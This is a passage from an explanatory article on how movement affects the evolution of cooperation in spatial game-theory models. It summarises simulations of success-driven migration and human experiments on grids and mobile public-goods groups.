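The chase depends on mutation between strategies. When Ichinose and colleagues switched mutation off, none of 100 runs produced chasing. In 89 runs, cooperators multiplied until the population reached the simulation's limit of 100,000, and in the other 11 everyone died. The 2009 model has no mutation, so the chase doesn't contradict its result. But the chase does show that cooperation can outlast the repeated collapse of individual clusters if new cooperators keep appearing elsewhere.

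### Moving to where payoffs are higher

Players can also choose a destination by what they would earn there. Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, call this success-driven migration. Their players live on a partly empty lattice with up to four neighbours each. A player first works out what it would earn at every empty site within a square around it. It moves to the best of these sites only if it would earn more there than at its present site. It then usually follows the copy-the-best rule.

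Moving this way helps cooperators because they are attracted to one another. With R = 1, T = 1.3 and S = −0.1, two cooperators who become neighbours both gain 1. When a defector moves next to a cooperator, the defector gains 1.3 but the cooperator loses 0.1, so the cooperator has a reason to leave. If a defector gets into a cluster, cooperators near the edge can move away and regroup, and a large cluster may split into several smaller ones. The defector ends up at the edge of one of these, where it often copies a more successful cooperator.

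Helbing and Yu tested the idea under conditions that strongly favoured defection. Everyone started as a defector. In each time step, 5 per cent of players moved to a random empty site and had their strategy reset, to defection 95 per cent of the time and to cooperation otherwise. Defection prevailed for a very long time. Then a few cooperators happened to form a large enough cluster, and cooperation spread quickly through the population. This never happened when players copied strategies but did not choose where to move.

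The final population had a large majority of cooperators, with a few defectors along the edges of clusters. It could not have become permanently uniform, because the resets kept producing both strategies. Without resets, this kind of movement could still preserve a mixture, because a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours already earns the most any cooperator can and so never moves. Two clusters with different strategies might therefore stay apart for ever, which random movement would not allow.

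Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni (2013), in *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, removed the random resets and varied the game, the copying rule and the distance at which players interact. They placed 1,000 players on a half-empty lattice, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors on average. In each update, a random player either copied or tried out some randomly chosen sites and moved to the best one. The final levels of cooperation, averaged over many payoff values, depended heavily on the copying rule:

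| Copying rule | Neighbouring sites | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best | 8 | all-C | 30–33 per cent cooperation |
| Copy-the-best | 28 or 80 | well above the well-mixed level | declines as the distance grows |
| Fermi, little noise | 8, 28 or 80 | almost 50 per cent | all-D |
| Fermi, much noise | 8 | almost 100 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

The 30–33 per cent is an average over the whole range of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so some games may end nearly all-C and others nearly all-D. In one mild Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1), Buesser and colleagues measured how long either strategy took to fall below 10 per cent, which suggests that populations in that game became almost uniform.

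Longer-range interaction hurts cooperators because defectors can exploit a cluster without being next to it. One example is a 3×3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, with T = 1.2 and S = −0.1. If each player has eight neighbours, the central cooperator earns 8 and the best-placed defector earns 3.6. With 28 neighbours, the central cooperator also plays 20 defectors, so its total falls to 6, while a defector beside the block can play seven of the cooperators and earn 8.4.

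The last row of the table is surprising because players in that case copied almost at random. A neighbour who earned 8 more had only a 52 per cent chance of being copied, against 50 per cent for one who earned the same. Defectors' higher payoffs therefore do little to help them spread, but players still move towards cooperators, so cooperators may have time to gather before defectors convert them.

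Trying more sites per move did not increase cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight neighbouring sites, players who tried only one site per move reached 33 to 41 per cent cooperation, slightly more than those who tried 20.

Moving towards higher payoffs can make the outcome worse. Yao and colleagues also simulated hawks and doves that moved equally often but preferred patches where their own strategy earned more. They kept the hawks' preference weak and gradually strengthened the doves'. Patterns appeared when doves were about 1.8 times as likely to choose a neighbouring patch that paid 0.1 more. At that point the average payoffs and numbers of both strategies fell sharply, leaving doves as a group worse off than without the preference.

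The corresponding equations are less reliable here. Doves earn more near other doves, so each dove that moves towards a patch crowded with doves makes it more attractive. When hawks and doves move at equal speeds and the doves' preference is strong enough to destabilise the uniform mixture, arbitrarily narrow bands of doves can grow, and the equations predict no definite patch size. Yao and colleagues fixed this by having individuals judge payoffs over a short stretch of space instead of at a single point. When they instead combined the doves' preference with much faster hawks, the equations predicted that average payoffs would rise for both strategies, but payoffs fell in the simulations, so the effect on payoffs in that case is unsettled.

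Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, report a similar contrast in equations that track the public good as it spreads through space. Patterns caused by faster defectors generally raised cooperation, but patterns caused by cooperators moving towards the good tended to lower it. Success-driven migration supported cooperation much better in Helbing and Yu's model, where players changed strategy by copying and the population stayed the same size.

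### Experiments with people

Experiments with human subjects can test whether people move towards cooperators, whether cooperative clusters last and whether defectors follow. They do not directly test the 2009 result, because people choose when to move and do not simply copy whoever earned more. Someone can also start cooperating when everyone else defects, or the reverse, so neither all-C nor all-D is an absorbing state. A lasting mixture of strategies in these experiments would therefore not refute the finding that random movement and copying leave only one strategy.

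Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, put subjects on a virtual grid. Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, let their subjects change groups.

| | Antonioni and colleagues | Ehrhart and Keser |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 80, in four sessions of 20 | 90, in ten populations of nine |
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma with up to eight neighbours | public goods game in groups of one to nine |
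| Length | two runs per session, each of at least 39 rounds | 30 rounds |
| Ways to move | to an adjacent empty cell | to another group or a new one, at a cost |
| Cooperation | fell from about 40 to 20 per cent of choices | averaged 52 per cent of the possible contribution, with a slight decline |

In the grid experiment, 20 subjects shared 64 cells. Each round, they chose whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours and then whether to move. Two cooperators earned 6 points each, and two defectors earned 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator earned nothing. Subjects could see their neighbours' strategies but not their earnings, so they could not have followed the 2009 copying rule.

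Small clusters of cooperators formed in most sessions but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges either left or began to defect. Antonioni and colleagues think moving failed to help because it changes several partnerships at once. A cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 6 points. Moving away from both means escaping the defector but giving up all 6 points. In earlier experiments on networks, where people could drop one partner and keep the rest, cooperation increased. By the end of the grid experiment, only 10 to 20 per cent of subjects were still moving in each round.

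The experiment had no comparison group of subjects who could not move. The conclusion that mobility made no difference comes from a comparison with earlier experiments with fixed positions, in which cooperation settled at a similar level. Those experiments used full grids, and some were much larger, so a modest effect of movement could have gone unnoticed.

In the group experiment, each subject received 10 tokens per round. A token was worth 1 unit to a subject who kept it, but if contributed, it paid every member of the group from 0.65 units in a pair to 0.33 in a group of nine. Changing groups cost 5 units.

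Three people who each contribute all their tokens earn 18 units apiece. If a fourth person joins and contributes nothing, the return per token falls from 0.6 to 0.55, and each contributor's earnings drop to 16.5. The newcomer earns 26.5, or 21.5 after paying to move, compared with 10 in a group where nobody contributes. Free-riders therefore have an incentive to pay to follow cooperators.

Groups went through a cycle in which high contributions attracted new members, contributions then fell, and people left. More cooperative subjects tended to leave groups that were still large and join small ones, whereas less cooperative subjects joined groups that had already grown. Both types moved about equally often, but at different times. Each population had an average of 41 changes of group, and no stable arrangement emerged.

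Some subjects gave up substantial earnings to attract other cooperators. In 21 of the 32 newly created groups, the founder contributed all 10 tokens while alone. This earned the founder only 7 units, or 2 after the cost of moving, whereas staying put and keeping the tokens would have earned at least 10. Ehrhart and Keser interpret the contribution as a signal of willingness to cooperate.

All ten populations had the same opportunity to move, so the experiment could not show how the amount of mobility affects cooperation. *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment* (Kobayashi, 2014) compared different levels of mobility among 168 participants. Greater mobility sped up the cycle in which groups grew and shrank, but it did not change how much people cooperated.
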